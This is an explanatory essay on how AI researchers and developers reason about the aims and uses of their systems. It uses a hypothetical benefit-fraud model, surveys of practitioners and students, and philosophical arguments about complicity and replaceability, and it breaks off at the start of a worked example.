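# How AI researchers and developers reason about the goals and applications of their systems

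## Who decides what an AI system is for, and when?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that do work people associate with intelligence, such as holding a conversation, recognising a face or predicting which loans will go unpaid. People decide what each system should do, what data it learns from and who may use it. They make some of these decisions openly in formal meetings, but many by default, as when an engineer trains a program on a set of records because they were already available.

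Practitioners and the people who pay them decide what an AI system is for. A practitioner is anyone who researches, designs, builds, tests or manages the system. Their decisions affect a wider group of stakeholders. A caseworker who reads a computer's fraud warning is a direct stakeholder because she uses the system. The family whose claim triggered the warning is an indirect stakeholder because the system affects them even though they don't use it.

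Researchers know relatively little about how organisations make the earliest decision, whether to build an AI system at all. Chappidi and Singh (2026) found in *To Build or Not to Build?* that work on responsible AI concentrates on systems already in use and seldom examines that choice.

### Aim and application

A system's aim is what its makers say it should achieve. An application is any use someone makes of the system, whether or not its makers intended that use. ELIZA, an early chatbot, shows how much the two can differ.

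Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA in the mid-1960s because he wanted computers to converse in English. The program had no knowledge of the world. It searched each typed sentence for keywords and applied a rule attached to the highest-ranking one it found. "Everybody" outranked "I", so a complaint about everybody could draw the reply "Who in particular are you thinking of?" *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023) recounts that Weizenbaum gave the program the manner of a psychotherapist because a therapist is one of the few people who can plausibly know almost nothing about what the other person is discussing.

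Weizenbaum built ELIZA to demonstrate conversation with a machine. Users confided in it, and he was startled at how quickly they became emotionally involved. According to The New Republic's *Does It Hold Up?*, some of his colleagues predicted cheap automated therapy for everyone. Within a few years, people were discussing the program as a form of health care.

### A worked case: flagging benefit claims

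A hypothetical city pays benefits to residents on low incomes. It asks a team for a model, a program that learns statistical patterns from past records, to flag claims for fraud investigation. The city receives 100,000 claims, of which 2,000 are fraudulent. The model catches 80% of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
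| Fraudulent claims | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Honest claims | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |
| All claims | 6,500 | 93,500 | 100,000 |

Only 1,600 of the 6,500 flagged claims, or about 25%, are fraudulent. Honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 49 to 1, so wrongly flagging a small share of them produces more flags than catching most of the fraud. Even if the model caught every fraudulent claim, only 29% of its flags would be correct (2,000 of 6,900). Cutting the share of honest claims it flags from 5% to 1% would raise the share of correct flags to 62% (1,600 of 2,580).

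The same model looks good next to checking claims at random. Random checks on 6,500 claims would find about 130 frauds, compared with the model's 1,600.

Whether 25% is good enough depends on what a flag triggers, which is a moral choice. If one city sends flagged files to a caseworker for a second look, most of the 4,900 honest claimants will never hear of it. If the other city, with the same error rates, stops payment until claimants prove their claims, 4,900 honest households go without rent or food money while they wait.

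### The points of decision

What counts as fraud and whether to build a fraud-detection model at all are also moral choices. In most organisations, different people make these choices at different times, sometimes without realising they have made them.

Senior managers or a customer usually choose the problem. In a university, the researcher or whoever runs the laboratory chooses it. Public bodies may have less freedom than their formal powers suggest. Chappidi and Singh cite interviews by Kawakami and colleagues, who found that pressure from outside organisations strongly influenced US public agencies' decisions about AI tools. In the benefit-fraud case, the head of the benefits office has probably decided whether to build a model before any engineer hears of the project. The same money could pay for clearer forms or more caseworkers, but a team told to build a fraud model has little opportunity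 to consider those alternatives. The team can still abandon the model before release, though Chappidi and Singh found that organisations often do so for reasons other than ethics.

Executives, investors and grant agencies control funding, as the military has for much of the history of computing. Their aims can differ from those of the researchers they fund. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) described a speech-recognition project whose chief sponsor, by his account, saw it as a long step toward "a fully automated battlefield". A linguist on that project could honestly have stated a quite different aim.

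The team then makes a seemingly technical choice, the target variable, which is the outcome the model learns to predict. Goals such as "find fraud" or "hire good people" don't specify one. An employer who wants good sales staff may settle for predicting sales figures because they are easy to count. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) draws on six months of fieldwork with a corporate data science team and follows a project on car loans. Business staff and data scientists negotiated the definition of the problem as they worked, rarely with explicit moral considerations in mind. The study covers one team in one company, but any project of this kind has to turn a vague goal into something measurable.

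For the city, choosing the target variable means choosing what counts as fraud. The team must decide, for example, whether to group a claimant who misread a form and reported her wages a month late with one who invented a child. If it groups them together, perhaps because the old records do not separate the two, more claims count as fraudulent and more of the model's flags count as correct. The model's reported accuracy can then improve even if it flags the same people.

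Past investigations are the obvious source of data, but investigators may have looked harder at some neighbourhoods than at others. Passi and Barocas describe the same flaw in policing, where developers use arrests as a stand-in for crime. They point out that if the training and test records contain the same mistakes, nobody can know when the model is wrong. The figures of 80% and 5% depend on knowing which 2,000 claims are fraudulent, and a real city would not know that.

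Engineers usually design the tests, and a product manager or the customer decides what score is good enough. Gogoll (2026) argues in *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* that one person rarely has all the knowledge needed to make a sound judgment. Developers know how the system behaves, while managers and specialists in the field know who will use it and how vulnerable those people are. An engineer on a fraud-detection model may know that a missing document raises a claim's fraud score, and a caseworker may know that people who have just fled a violent home often arrive without documents. Unless they talk, neither will see that the model tends to give these people higher scores. Gogoll adds that colleagues may discount an engineer who raises such a problem, because they trust engineers on code but not on ethics.

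His case is mainly theoretical, but it fits the findings of *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI* (Rani, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025). Based on seven interviews and 51 survey responses, the study found that organisations had ethical guidelines but did too little to apply them in everyday development. The researchers recruited participants partly through their own contacts, so the result is suggestive at best.

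University researchers mostly decide for themselves whether to publish, subject to editors and peer reviewers. Companies commonly require a manager's approval to publish. Executives generally decide whether to release a system to users, with advice from lawyers and safety staff. The form of release matters because a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers but cannot recall copies of one whose files it has put online.

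Selling a system gives the customer much of the control over how it is used. Suppose the first city used the fraud model's flags to prompt a second reading of the file, and the supplier then sells the model to a second city, which uses the flags to suspend payments. A contract could forbid that use if the sales staff and the buyer's purchasing office agreed, but the engineers who know about the 4,900 probably won't take part in those negotiations, and may not think it their responsibility. Widder and Nafus, whose 2023 study Gogoll cites, found that building software in separate modules encourages engineers to pass responsibility for harms to other teams along the supply chain.

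### The Collingridge dilemma

Timing complicates decisions about what an AI system is for. In 1980 David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, people have built budgets and habits around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) applies the dilemma to AI and quotes Collingridge's summary that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

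Before launching its fraud-detection system, the city could redefine fraud in an afternoon. Three years later, a change would be harder because the city may have let investigators go, signed a support contract and planned its spending around the money it expects to recover. Legislators may not act before then. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) pairs the dilemma with the "pacing problem", the inability of legal institutions to keep up with technical change. Practitioners and their employers therefore make many early decisions, whether or not they want that responsibility.

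Collingridge proposed ways to deal with this problem, which Genus and Stirling (2018) recover in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. They complain that writers on responsible innovation cite him far more than they engage with him. He advised keeping several technical options open, preferring designs that tolerate error, and choosing technologies that people can correct later. The city might follow this advice by running the model in one district first, continuing some random checks, and keeping staff who can investigate without it.

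The dilemma is also worse for some technologies than for others. The UCLA Law Review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* reports that risk management has worked better where people understood how the harm came about, or could build precautions into equipment and bureaucratic routine. It has worked less well for risks that depend on how people respond to an innovation, and for "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities". A general-purpose chatbot fits that last description closely. The fraud model fits it much less well, because anyone who has the error rates can calculate the 4,900 false flags before launch, though nobody can calculate how caseworkers will treat a flag after they have seen a thousand of them.

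Gogoll objects instead that the dilemma identifies a problem of timing but doesn't explain why the knowledge is missing. He argues that some of it exists from the start, but nobody has asked the engineer or caseworker who has it.

### Two researchers who questioned their own field

People give three kinds of moral reasons for or against building something. Reasons of consequence concern the good and harm an action causes. Reasons of duty concern what people owe one another regardless of the results, such as honesty or fair treatment. Reasons of character concern what sort of person someone becomes by doing the work, or what sort of profession theirs becomes.

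In *A Scientist Rebels*, a letter that the Atlantic Monthly published in 1947, the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener gave at least two kinds of reason for refusing to share a paper he had written for the government during the war. A scientist working on guided missiles at an aircraft company had asked him for it. Wiener (1947) wrote that the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that "to provide scientific information is not a necessarily innocent act". His first kind of reason concerned consequences: he thought that spreading information about a weapon made its use practically certain, and that guided missiles could serve only to kill foreign civilians indiscriminately. But he also held that, because he did not wish to take part in bombing defenceless people, he had to take responsibility for whom he gave information to, and that reason applies even if the refusal changes nothing.

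He suspected that his protest would change very little, because the company could get the paper elsewhere with enough effort. He called the protest *pro forma* but said he was glad of the chance to raise the issue. According to Strand's *The 'Rebellious Scientist' Who Inspired Kurt Vonnegut*, he also cancelled a talk that January at a symposium on high-speed calculating machines because the military had funded the event.

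Weizenbaum's doubts grew out of ELIZA. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he granted that computers could make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, and might even get some of them right, but held that people ought not to give them such work. He wrote that the limits on applying computers are "statable only in terms of oughts" (quoted in Berry 2024, *Judging Computation*). Better computers do not by themselves refute this argument. Weizenbaum saw no way to bound the intelligence a computer might reach, but argued that it would remain alien to some human concerns. He also feared that therapy by machine would lead patients to regard themselves as objects, and compared this to the way many surgeons come to see everyone, themselves included, as things to cut and sew.

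The Stanford computer scientist Bruce Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, thought Weizenbaum's questions were important but found his guidelines unusable. He noted that it is sometimes right to treat people as anonymous, as in voting. Weizenbaum wanted researchers to renounce projects with irreversible and not entirely foreseeable side effects, and Buchanan replied that almost any research interesting enough to apply has side effects that nobody can foresee. An appeal to conscience also gives the public nothing to check. He preferred programs that can display their reasoning to managers who understand it and are willing to overrule it. In the benefit-fraud case, a caseworker would be able to see why the program flagged a claim and dismiss the flag, though Weizenbaum might well answer that judging a stranger's honesty was never a task for the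 machine.

Weizenbaum had called some lines of research obscene. In *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, John McCarthy (1976), an organiser of the 1956 conference on artificial intelligence at Dartmouth College, asked for a definition and how a graduate student could be sure of not committing the offence. He also feared that once people regard work as obscene, someone will propose a way to prevent it.

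Practitioners now have several methods for addressing questions like McCarthy's. Professional codes, in which a professional body states how its members should act, are older than the quarrel. Müller (2022), in *The History of Digital Ethics*, dates the American electrical engineers' first principles of conduct to 1912 and the first guidelines of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American computing society, to 1966. In ethics review, people outside a project examine its possible harms. Value-sensitive design turns stakeholders' values into technical requirements, and reflective practice has practitioners examine their own assumptions as they work. In company review, a firm decides which uses and releases to allow.

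## What reasons do researchers and developers give for what they work on?

Wiener and Weizenbaum published their reasons, but most practitioners never have to publish theirs, so social scientists have looked for them in research papers, surveys and interviews.

### Reasons in research papers

For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues studied 100 highly cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two leading conferences on machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. They chose papers from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019 so that a short-lived trend would not dominate the result.

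The team read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion. They graded how well the authors connected the work to a social need and how far they discussed possible harm, then labelled each sentence with any qualities it presented as desirable, such as accuracy or speed. A second reader graded 40% of the papers. Agreement between the pairs of readers was 0.60 on social need and 0.79 on harm, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

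In 68 of the 100 papers, the researchers named no social need. In 17 they named one without explaining how the work would serve it, in 11 they gave some explanation, and they argued the connection rigorously in only 4. They discussed possible harm in one paper and mentioned it briefly in another. They did neither in the other 98, which included work on face-swapping and on identifying people in images. The researchers more often recommended their work for its performance (96 papers), its ability to cope with new data (89) and its efficiency (84).

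These are the reasons that authors expected reviewers to reward, which may not be why they chose the work. A researcher who hopes to catch cancers earlier might leave that out of a paper to fit a page limit, and a theorem may not serve any need that people can identify yet. Still, the study shows that researchers could reach the top of their field without saying whom their work would help or hurt.

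The newest of those papers is from 2019. Leading conferences have since begun asking authors for statements about social impact. *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (2025) notes that these statements tend to be optimistic, possibly because authors write them with reviewers in mind.

### What practitioners tell surveys

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 4,260 people who had recently written AI papers, 87% of whom thought AI's benefits at least matched its risks. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 54% saw more benefits than risks, 33% saw them as about equal, and 9% saw more risks. Three quarters hoped for better access to education. Respondents also favoured more government funding for AI in healthcare and education, and were much less supportive of military AI.

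Two thirds of respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for their effects in the world. Yet when asked what worried them most, nearly a quarter named some form of misuse by others, such as crime or blind trust in a system's answers. O'Donovan and colleagues see some evidence here of a "division of moral labour", in which scientists are responsible for research and society for how it is used. The two findings are easier to reconcile if some respondents took "the people who create AI systems" to mean companies and their executives.

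The survey ran in the summer of 2024, and only about 5% of the people invited completed it. More than three quarters of respondents worked at universities or research organisations, so the survey is weaker evidence about companies, where much of the most advanced work now happens.

*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) reports more negative views from a smaller survey. Of the 76 practitioners questioned in 2025, 46% judged AI's present effect on society to be negative. Loakman and Lin suggest that some of these people stay in the field to steer it in a better direction. That is plausible, but they may also stay for the salary, and the published results don't separate the two motives. The results also don't show that opinion worsened between 2024 and 2025, because Loakman and Lin recruited through university email lists, social media and industry contacts and asked about effects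 on society, while O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers to weigh risks against benefits.

Opinions about AI in general are a poor guide to why someone accepts a particular project. Researchers distinguish between applications when asked about specific ones. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that 524 machine-learning researchers overwhelmingly opposed colleagues working on lethal autonomous weapons, but objected less to other military work, particularly logistics.

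### Choosing a first job

People looking for a job have to weigh their principles against other things they want. Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis*, surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States, almost all from universities that required some teaching on ethics. Each respondent ranked six considerations by importance and could add a seventh.

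| Consideration | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Pay | 2.31 |
| Professional development | 3.26 |
| Work-life balance | 3.38 |
| Location | 3.47 |
| Workplace culture | 4.09 |
| Ethical concerns | 5.01 |

Ethical concerns ranked last of the six considerations, and 65% of the students had applied to at least one of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. Ethics may still influence students who rank it low. For example, a student who would never build weapons might rule out arms makers, choose among the remaining employers by salary, and honestly rank pay first.

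Among the study's 90 respondents who were in their fourth year or had recently graduated, 48% had no concern about military use of their work, while 30% were concerned or strongly concerned. The students estimated that only 17% of the field shared this concern. Abdalla and colleagues conclude that students underestimate how much their peers care.

The questionnaire supports a weaker conclusion. It asked students to pick the statement that best described *most* job-seeking graduates, and 17% picked one that expressed concern. The other 83% thought the typical graduate had only slight concern or none, which was true of most students in the sample.

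The wording also matters for judging whether students were hypocritical. A student who chose "concern" meant that she would avoid teams that might contribute to military work but would still apply to other teams at the same company, so she could apply to Amazon's shopping business without contradicting herself. Only "strong concern", which 12.5% chose, meant avoiding the company altogether.

If students had applied to a company linked to one of their concerns, the survey showed them examples of that company's conduct. Of these students, 55% said they were now less likely to apply there. Many already knew at least some of the examples, including 10 of the 12 students whose concern was mental health. Between 12 and 17 students on each issue said whether they had already heard the examples, so the 55% probably comes from few people. It also measures only what they said they intended to do.

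The researchers recruited students through university departments, professors and student forums on Reddit. They warn that people who answer unpaid surveys tend to be more socially engaged than average, so students in general may care less than the respondents did. The researchers also chose the five issues themselves, and a student who worried mainly about something else could look indifferent. They describe the work as a pilot for a larger survey.

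### Moral disengagement

Many students explained why they would work for a company whose conduct troubled them, or why it did not trouble them much. The researchers classed the most common type of explanation, which 18% of respondents gave, as moral disengagement. This is the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for how people keep a good opinion of themselves by separating their moral standards from their actions. They may recast what they do as good, pass responsibility to somebody else or play down the harm. One student played down surveillance by asking "what's the worst they could do to me?"

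The label describes what an explanation does for the person who gives it, and the explanation may still be true. A student who says his team would only store files for the army may be protecting his self-image, but he may also be right that storage contributes little to anyone's death. Each common justification therefore needs to be tested separately. One test case is an engineer who works on the second city's benefit-fraud model, which stops payments to 4,900 honest households.

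A researcher or developer might say that **the tool is neutral**. Widder and Nafus heard this most from people who build general-purpose tools, as they report in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (2022), the preprint of their 2023 article. One toolmaker compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making equipment, which a customer then uses to make gun barrels. He said, "I don't know how I stop [harm], because I didn't make the gun."

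Some tools can serve very different purposes. A general method for ranking records could find people who have failed to claim money they are owed as easily as people who have claimed too much. A model that a team has trained on past fraud investigations, and that raises a claimant's score when a document is missing, is much less general. Even general tools can make particular uses easier or harder. One engineer told Widder and Nafus that his team had removed parts of its software that would have made it too easy to turn a program that detects faces into one that identifies people. Others could still build such a program, but they would have to do more of the work themselves.

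Developers disagree about bias and responsibility. In *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), one participant says that "there's no such thing as bias in an AI", while another argues that developers can't push responsibility onto the data.

### "My part is small"

The engineer could instead say that her part is small, or too far from the harm. Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 people who worked on AI in companies, universities and open-source projects, where volunteers and firms publish code for anyone to use, and they explain why this can seem obvious to the people doing the work. Programmers build large systems from modules, self-contained pieces of code that other people can use without knowing how they work. This lets a team divide up a job and finish it faster, but each person also learns to treat whatever lies outside their module as somebody else's concern.

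Interviewees at every stage of development placed responsibility elsewhere. A researcher who had devised a way to improve models called it a general procedure with endless applications, and saw no dangers in it beyond those of machine learning in general. An engineer who assembled translation software from existing parts thought the client who deployed it had final responsibility. A technical lead at a company making virtual-reality software for defence customers worked much closer to the users, but was glad to have programme managers between him and them, which let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects".

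These researchers and developers knew about the harms and mostly did not deny them. They thought dealing with harm was someone else's job, and often nobody had given them time for it. They could consider the harms more broadly outside their work role. When friends asked one of them whether his work helped drones kill people, he found the subject hard to avoid: "You can't say it's not true because it is true."

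Widder and Nafus interviewed a small sample that included only one woman, and they recruited partly through their own contacts. A larger survey of 414 people in 43 countries fits the pattern, though it wasn't designed to test it. In *Ethics Practices in AI Development*, Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer (2025) found that security and privacy staff focused mainly on encryption and access control, and less on other ethical questions.

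Someone who played a small part in building a system could have prevented less of its harm alone, but a small share of a large harm can still be large. If 50 people contributed equally to the city's system, each person's share of the 4,900 suspended households is 98. Dividing blame like this is crude, because some of the 50 could have stopped the suspensions and others could not. But it shows that the excuse depends on how small a person's effect was, which a short list of tasks doesn't establish.

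When everyone gives the same excuse, the result is what *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes as a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each organisation can plausibly blame another. Suppose our engineer wrote only the module that checks for missing documents, and a colleague wrote the one that adds up the score. If neither mentions that people who have fled violent homes often lack documents, the caseworker receives a high score and no warning.

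Widder and Nafus propose three changes. Teams could keep the modules but attach a record of known flaws that each new user adds to. Companies could strengthen their links with one another through contracts and customers who ask harder questions. Or developers could stop trying to build for everyone and work at length with the particular people a system will affect. The first is the easiest to adopt, but it gives no say to people harmed by a system. The third gives them the most say, but the work is slower and the resulting systems are harder to use elsewhere.

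### "It's up to the managers, or the law"

Some of the students said managers were responsible, and others hoped for legislation. On mental health, some blamed users. "People need more self control," one wrote. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) similarly found that working developers passed the main responsibility to users, even when they were committed to preventing harm.

The public partly agrees with engineers who place responsibility on the people above them. When YouGov asked Britons whom they mainly blamed for an AI system's breach of another company's computers, 55% to 58% of each age group chose the AI company. In most age groups, only 10% to 14% chose the individual researchers or engineers.

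Managers have powers that engineers lack. One of Widder and Nafus's interviewees learned from an announcement that executives had cancelled two of his team's contracts on ethical grounds. He agreed with the decision but had no part in it. It would be unfair to blame him for contracts he had no power to sign or cancel.

Passing responsibility upwards works only if engineers also pass on what they know. The head of the benefits office can't weigh a flaw that no engineer has reported. Relying on the law has a similar weakness, since legislators often act after a system is in use, and a legal practice can still leave honest people without rent money. The justification is stronger for an engineer who has told her managers what she knows than for one who has kept quiet because the decision wasn't hers.

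### "They're all as bad as each other"

Some students thought they couldn't avoid working for companies whose practices troubled them. "When a company gets large enough, it's inevitable," one wrote. Those worried about exploitative working conditions were especially likely to say that they would have no job if they ruled out every offending company.

This argument has some merit, even for people who stay in universities. Birhane and colleagues found that 79% of the influential papers from 2018 and 2019 had authors or funding from corporations. But it is much easier to support the claim that every employer does some harm than that they all do the same amount. An engineer who says that all fraud systems make mistakes is right, but she still has a reason to prefer the city that reviews flagged files to the one that stops payments.

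Pew Research Center's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* reports that AI experts at universities were also much more likely than those in industry to lack confidence that companies would use AI responsibly. The university experts might have better judgment, or people with doubts may avoid industry, which would mean that some of them do find an alternative to working there.

### "The benefits outweigh the harm"

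This justification differs from the others because people who use it accept that their work has effects and that they should answer for them. Some students sincerely held a version of it. Several Americans saw military work as service to their country, and one said it would be an honour. Calling this moral disengagement would assume that the work conflicted with their standards, and these students saw no such conflict.

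Other students counted benefits to themselves. One wrote that "the benefits of network and growth opportunities outweigh my personal contribution" to unethical acts. This may explain the student's choice, but because other people bear the harm, it doesn't show that the work does more good than harm.

An engineer also can't justify one city's fraud model by citing the 87% of researchers who thought AI's benefits at least matched its risks, because they were judging AI as a whole. She would need to know how much money the model's 1,600 correct flags recover, what the 4,900 wrong ones cost, and whether the city could recover as much another way. She would also have to consider who gains and who loses. The city keeps the savings while honest claimants miss their rent, and a net benefit doesn't by itself justify that. A large majority of respondents to O'Donovan and colleagues' survey worried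 that AI would benefit some members of the public more than others.

### When the job market decides

One student said they would take an internship "from Satan if it means I don't go homeless". Others said that they would be grateful for any computing job, or that they were in no position to restrict their search. Abdalla and colleagues note that unemployment among Canadians aged 15 to 24 had reached 14.5%.

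These answers differ from moral disengagement. The student who mentions Satan has kept his standard and says he can't afford to act on it. He hasn't persuaded himself that the employer is good or that somebody else is to blame. Need of this kind doesn't make the work less harmful, but it limits what others can fairly demand of him, much as we expect less of a witness who would lose her home by testifying.

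Needing a job is a different reason from wanting better pay or a better career. Canadian students more often described desperation for a job, while Americans more often cited pay and career progress, and one said his decision depended on how much the company would pay for his morals. In principle, one could distinguish need from ambition by finding out whether a person would choose differently if a comparable job were available elsewhere. The survey can't test this, and its authors concede that pay might have been a major motive in any economy. They suggest giving students better alternatives, for example by supporting those who seek public-interest work, much as loan forgiveness supports some American law graduates who go into public service.

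The constraint of financial need also changes over a career. A graduate with rent due has few choices, while an experienced engineer with savings and other offers has more, and can no longer justify her work by the job market she graduated into. Students also argued that if they turned the job down, the company would hire someone else, an argument that doesn't depend on need.

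## Does it matter that someone else would build it anyway?

The students who told Abdalla and colleagues that the company would just hire someone else were using the replaceability argument. It has four steps:

1. Someone will build the system whether or not I take part.
2. So my taking part adds no harm.
3. Only added harm counts against an act.
4. So I may take part.

A stronger version of the argument is that I would build the system more carefully than whoever would otherwise get the job. Taking the job would then reduce harm, and if harm is all that matters, I ought to take it.

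Suppose the second city, which stops payment to everyone its fraud model flags, advertises for an engineer. One applicant dislikes the plan but expects the city to fill the job within a month. According to the basic argument, she does nothing wrong by taking it. According to the careful-builder version, she may even do some good, because she knows that people who have fled violent homes often lack documents, and the next applicant may not know this.

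This argument can be used to excuse too much. Glover (1975), in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, pointed out that someone will always be willing to work as a hired killer or to run a gas chamber at Belsen. Few people would accept the excuse in these cases. But Glover, an Oxford philosopher, judged acts mainly by their consequences, and he thought the argument was very hard to refute for anyone who does.

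### George and the weapons laboratory

The best-known test case comes from Bernard Williams's half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to a contemporary who has no such scruples and would probably advance the research faster. This man's zeal alarms even the older chemist.

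Williams designed the case so that the consequences favour George taking the job. George should obviously accept according to utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall, but Williams thought this was the wrong answer.

### Will someone else build it?

George knows who would replace him because the older chemist has told him. Williams's later essay *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence* calls this a "reliable choice", meaning one where it is certain beyond reasonable doubt that refusing will lead to the worse outcome.

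The applicant in the second city can only predict that someone else would build the system. The city might find nobody, hire someone who can't make the model work, or lose its budget while it looks. Even a small chance of stopping the project matters if the harm is large. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes engineers who ignore a one-in-a-million daily chance that a part of a nuclear reactor will fail and cause a catastrophe. With many such parts in many reactors, the catastrophe would happen fairly soon. If the applicant's refusal has a 1% chance of stopping the second city's system, it spares 49 of the 4,900 honest households on average.

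Replacements also differ in skill. If a gifted chemist turns down a weapons laboratory and a mediocre one takes the post, the research slows down, so the argument is weakest for the people employers most want. It still applies to George only because he would do the job with less enthusiasm than his rival. Glover considered a scientist who plans to work as slowly as he can without losing his job. The scientist would have to deceive his colleagues constantly, and Glover doubted that he could confine the habit to work.

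People who refuse can also be too optimistic. Williams complained that utilitarians and their opponents both treat a convenient possibility as highly probable. Someone who says "perhaps nobody else will do it" needs evidence as much as someone who says that somebody will.

Williams also conceded that his example might leave out other courses of action. The applicant, for example, could offer to build the model on condition that a caseworker reads each flagged file before the city stops a payment.

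### Does taking part add any harm?

Even when someone else would certainly take the job, a scientist's choice has other effects. Glover observed that a scientist who turns down weapons research can look for more useful work, while the other candidates may not care whether their work is useful. Colleagues who respect him may think better of weapons research if he accepts, whereas refusing on principle may make it slightly less respectable and lets him campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. People who resign over military contracts may also hope to make such work less respectable.

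Glover admitted that such side effects won't always settle the matter. For a scientist with little influence, a large family and no other prospects, the consequences may still favour taking the job. Williams was more sceptical about appeals to remote effects in general. He thought utilitarians accepted much weaker evidence for such effects when they supported a respectable answer than when they supported an unconventional one.

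Glover described a side effect he called a spiral, in which each person's choice makes others more likely to choose the same way, as when people sell a currency because others are selling it. One engineer's refusal may make it easier for others to refuse, and one company's entry into a market may lead others to enter. Glover warned that people often can't tell where a spiral will begin or how fast it will grow.

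People also mistake very little harm for no harm. Glover imagined 100 armed bandits who each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. Feeling guilty, they return a week later and each take one bean from each of the 100 bowls, which still adds up to a whole lunch per bandit. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so every bandit goes home believing he has harmed nobody, but the villagers have no lunch. Glover concluded that when harm comes in degrees, each person is responsible for a fraction of it.

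The bean example is a good reply to an engineer who says that her module adds only slightly to a system's errors, but not to George, because somebody else would do his whole job if he turned it down.

### Can an act be wrong if it adds no harm?

Dividing credit for an outcome among the people who contributed can also mislead. Parfit imagines 100 trapped miners whom four people can save by standing on a platform. A fifth person can either join them or save ten other people elsewhere on her own. Joining looks better if she counts her share of the rescue, which would be 20 lives. But the other four would save the miners without her, so if she joins them, the ten other people die needlessly. Parfit concludes that she should compare what happens if she acts with what happens if she doesn't.

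This seems to help the replaceability argument. If the fifth rescuer does no good because the miners would have lived anyway, a builder does no harm when someone else would have built the system anyway. Parfit answers with a case in which two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither shot makes a difference, given the other, but it would be absurd to say that neither person acted wrongly. Parfit argues that an act that adds no harm can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. If he is right, the replaceability argument is wrong to assume that only added harm counts.

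His principle precisely states the objection from complicity, which is that people share responsibility for a wrong they join in, even if it would have happened without them. It clearly applies to engineers who work together on one harmful system. It applies less clearly to George, because both gunmen fire, whereas George's rival never works in the laboratory if George takes the job.

Parfit's poisoning cases are closer to George's position. In the first, X tricks a man into drinking poison that will kill him painfully within minutes, and Y kills him painlessly before it takes effect. If Y would have killed the man even without the poison, Parfit holds that both acted wrongly, because the man would have lived only if both had acted differently. In the second case, Y would never have harmed the man, but knows that he is about to die and can save another person's life by doing something that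 also kills the man at once. Here, Parfit says, Y acts rightly and X alone acts wrongly.

The cases suggest asking any builder who points to a rival whether he would stop if the rival did. If he would build the system regardless, he resembles the Y who was going to kill the man anyway. If he builds only because the rival's system is certain to be built, and his own makes the outcome less bad, he has a better defence. Still, Y acts after the victim has swallowed the poison, whereas a rival's system often doesn't exist yet, and the builder's own decision may affect whether it ever does.

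### Integrity and clean hands

Williams rejected the same premise for a different reason. If only outcomes count, people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, an idea he called negative responsibility. George must then treat his rival's research as though it were his own, and what he ought to do depends on the rival's plans. But opposing these weapons may be one of the commitments that give George's life its purpose. Williams wrote that demanding he drop it whenever another person's plans change the calculation is "in the most literal sense, an attack on his integrity".

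Williams thought consequences could sometimes outweigh integrity. In a companion case, soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives, and their captain offers to free nineteen if a traveller named Jim kills one. Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should accept. Far more is at stake than in George's case, and the captives are in front of Jim, begging him to do it.

Glover replied that people who put their own purity first leave other people worse off. He retold a story from *The Brothers Karamazov* about a wicked old woman in a lake of fire. Her one good deed was giving a beggar an onion, so her guardian angel holds it out to her and starts to pull her free. When other sinners grab hold, she kicks them away because it is *her* onion, and it breaks. Glover also thought that people confuse admiring someone's character with agreeing with his decision. A refusal can show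 honesty and a horror of killing and still be a mistake.

In his later essay, Williams accepted that some refusals are self-indulgent. A man who refuses to make weapons is self-indulgent if his main concern is his image of himself as someone who would never make them, but not if he is thinking about the weapons. A utilitarian can be self-indulgent too, for instance if he abandons someone who depends on him because he likes to see himself as a servant of the general good.

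Integrity is also limited as a guide for practitioners because it protects only the commitments people already have. It gives George a reason to refuse the job, but it doesn't give his keen rival one. The students who had no concern about military use of their work would not betray any commitment by taking George's job. George also has a commitment to his children, and integrity alone doesn't determine which commitment should give way.

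### A worked example

The careful-builder version is a claim about amounts of harm. Suppose a careful team expects its system to cause 90 units of harm and a careless rival's to cause 100, and only one of them will build. If the team declines, the rival builds with probability *p*. Otherwise nobody builds and there is no harm.

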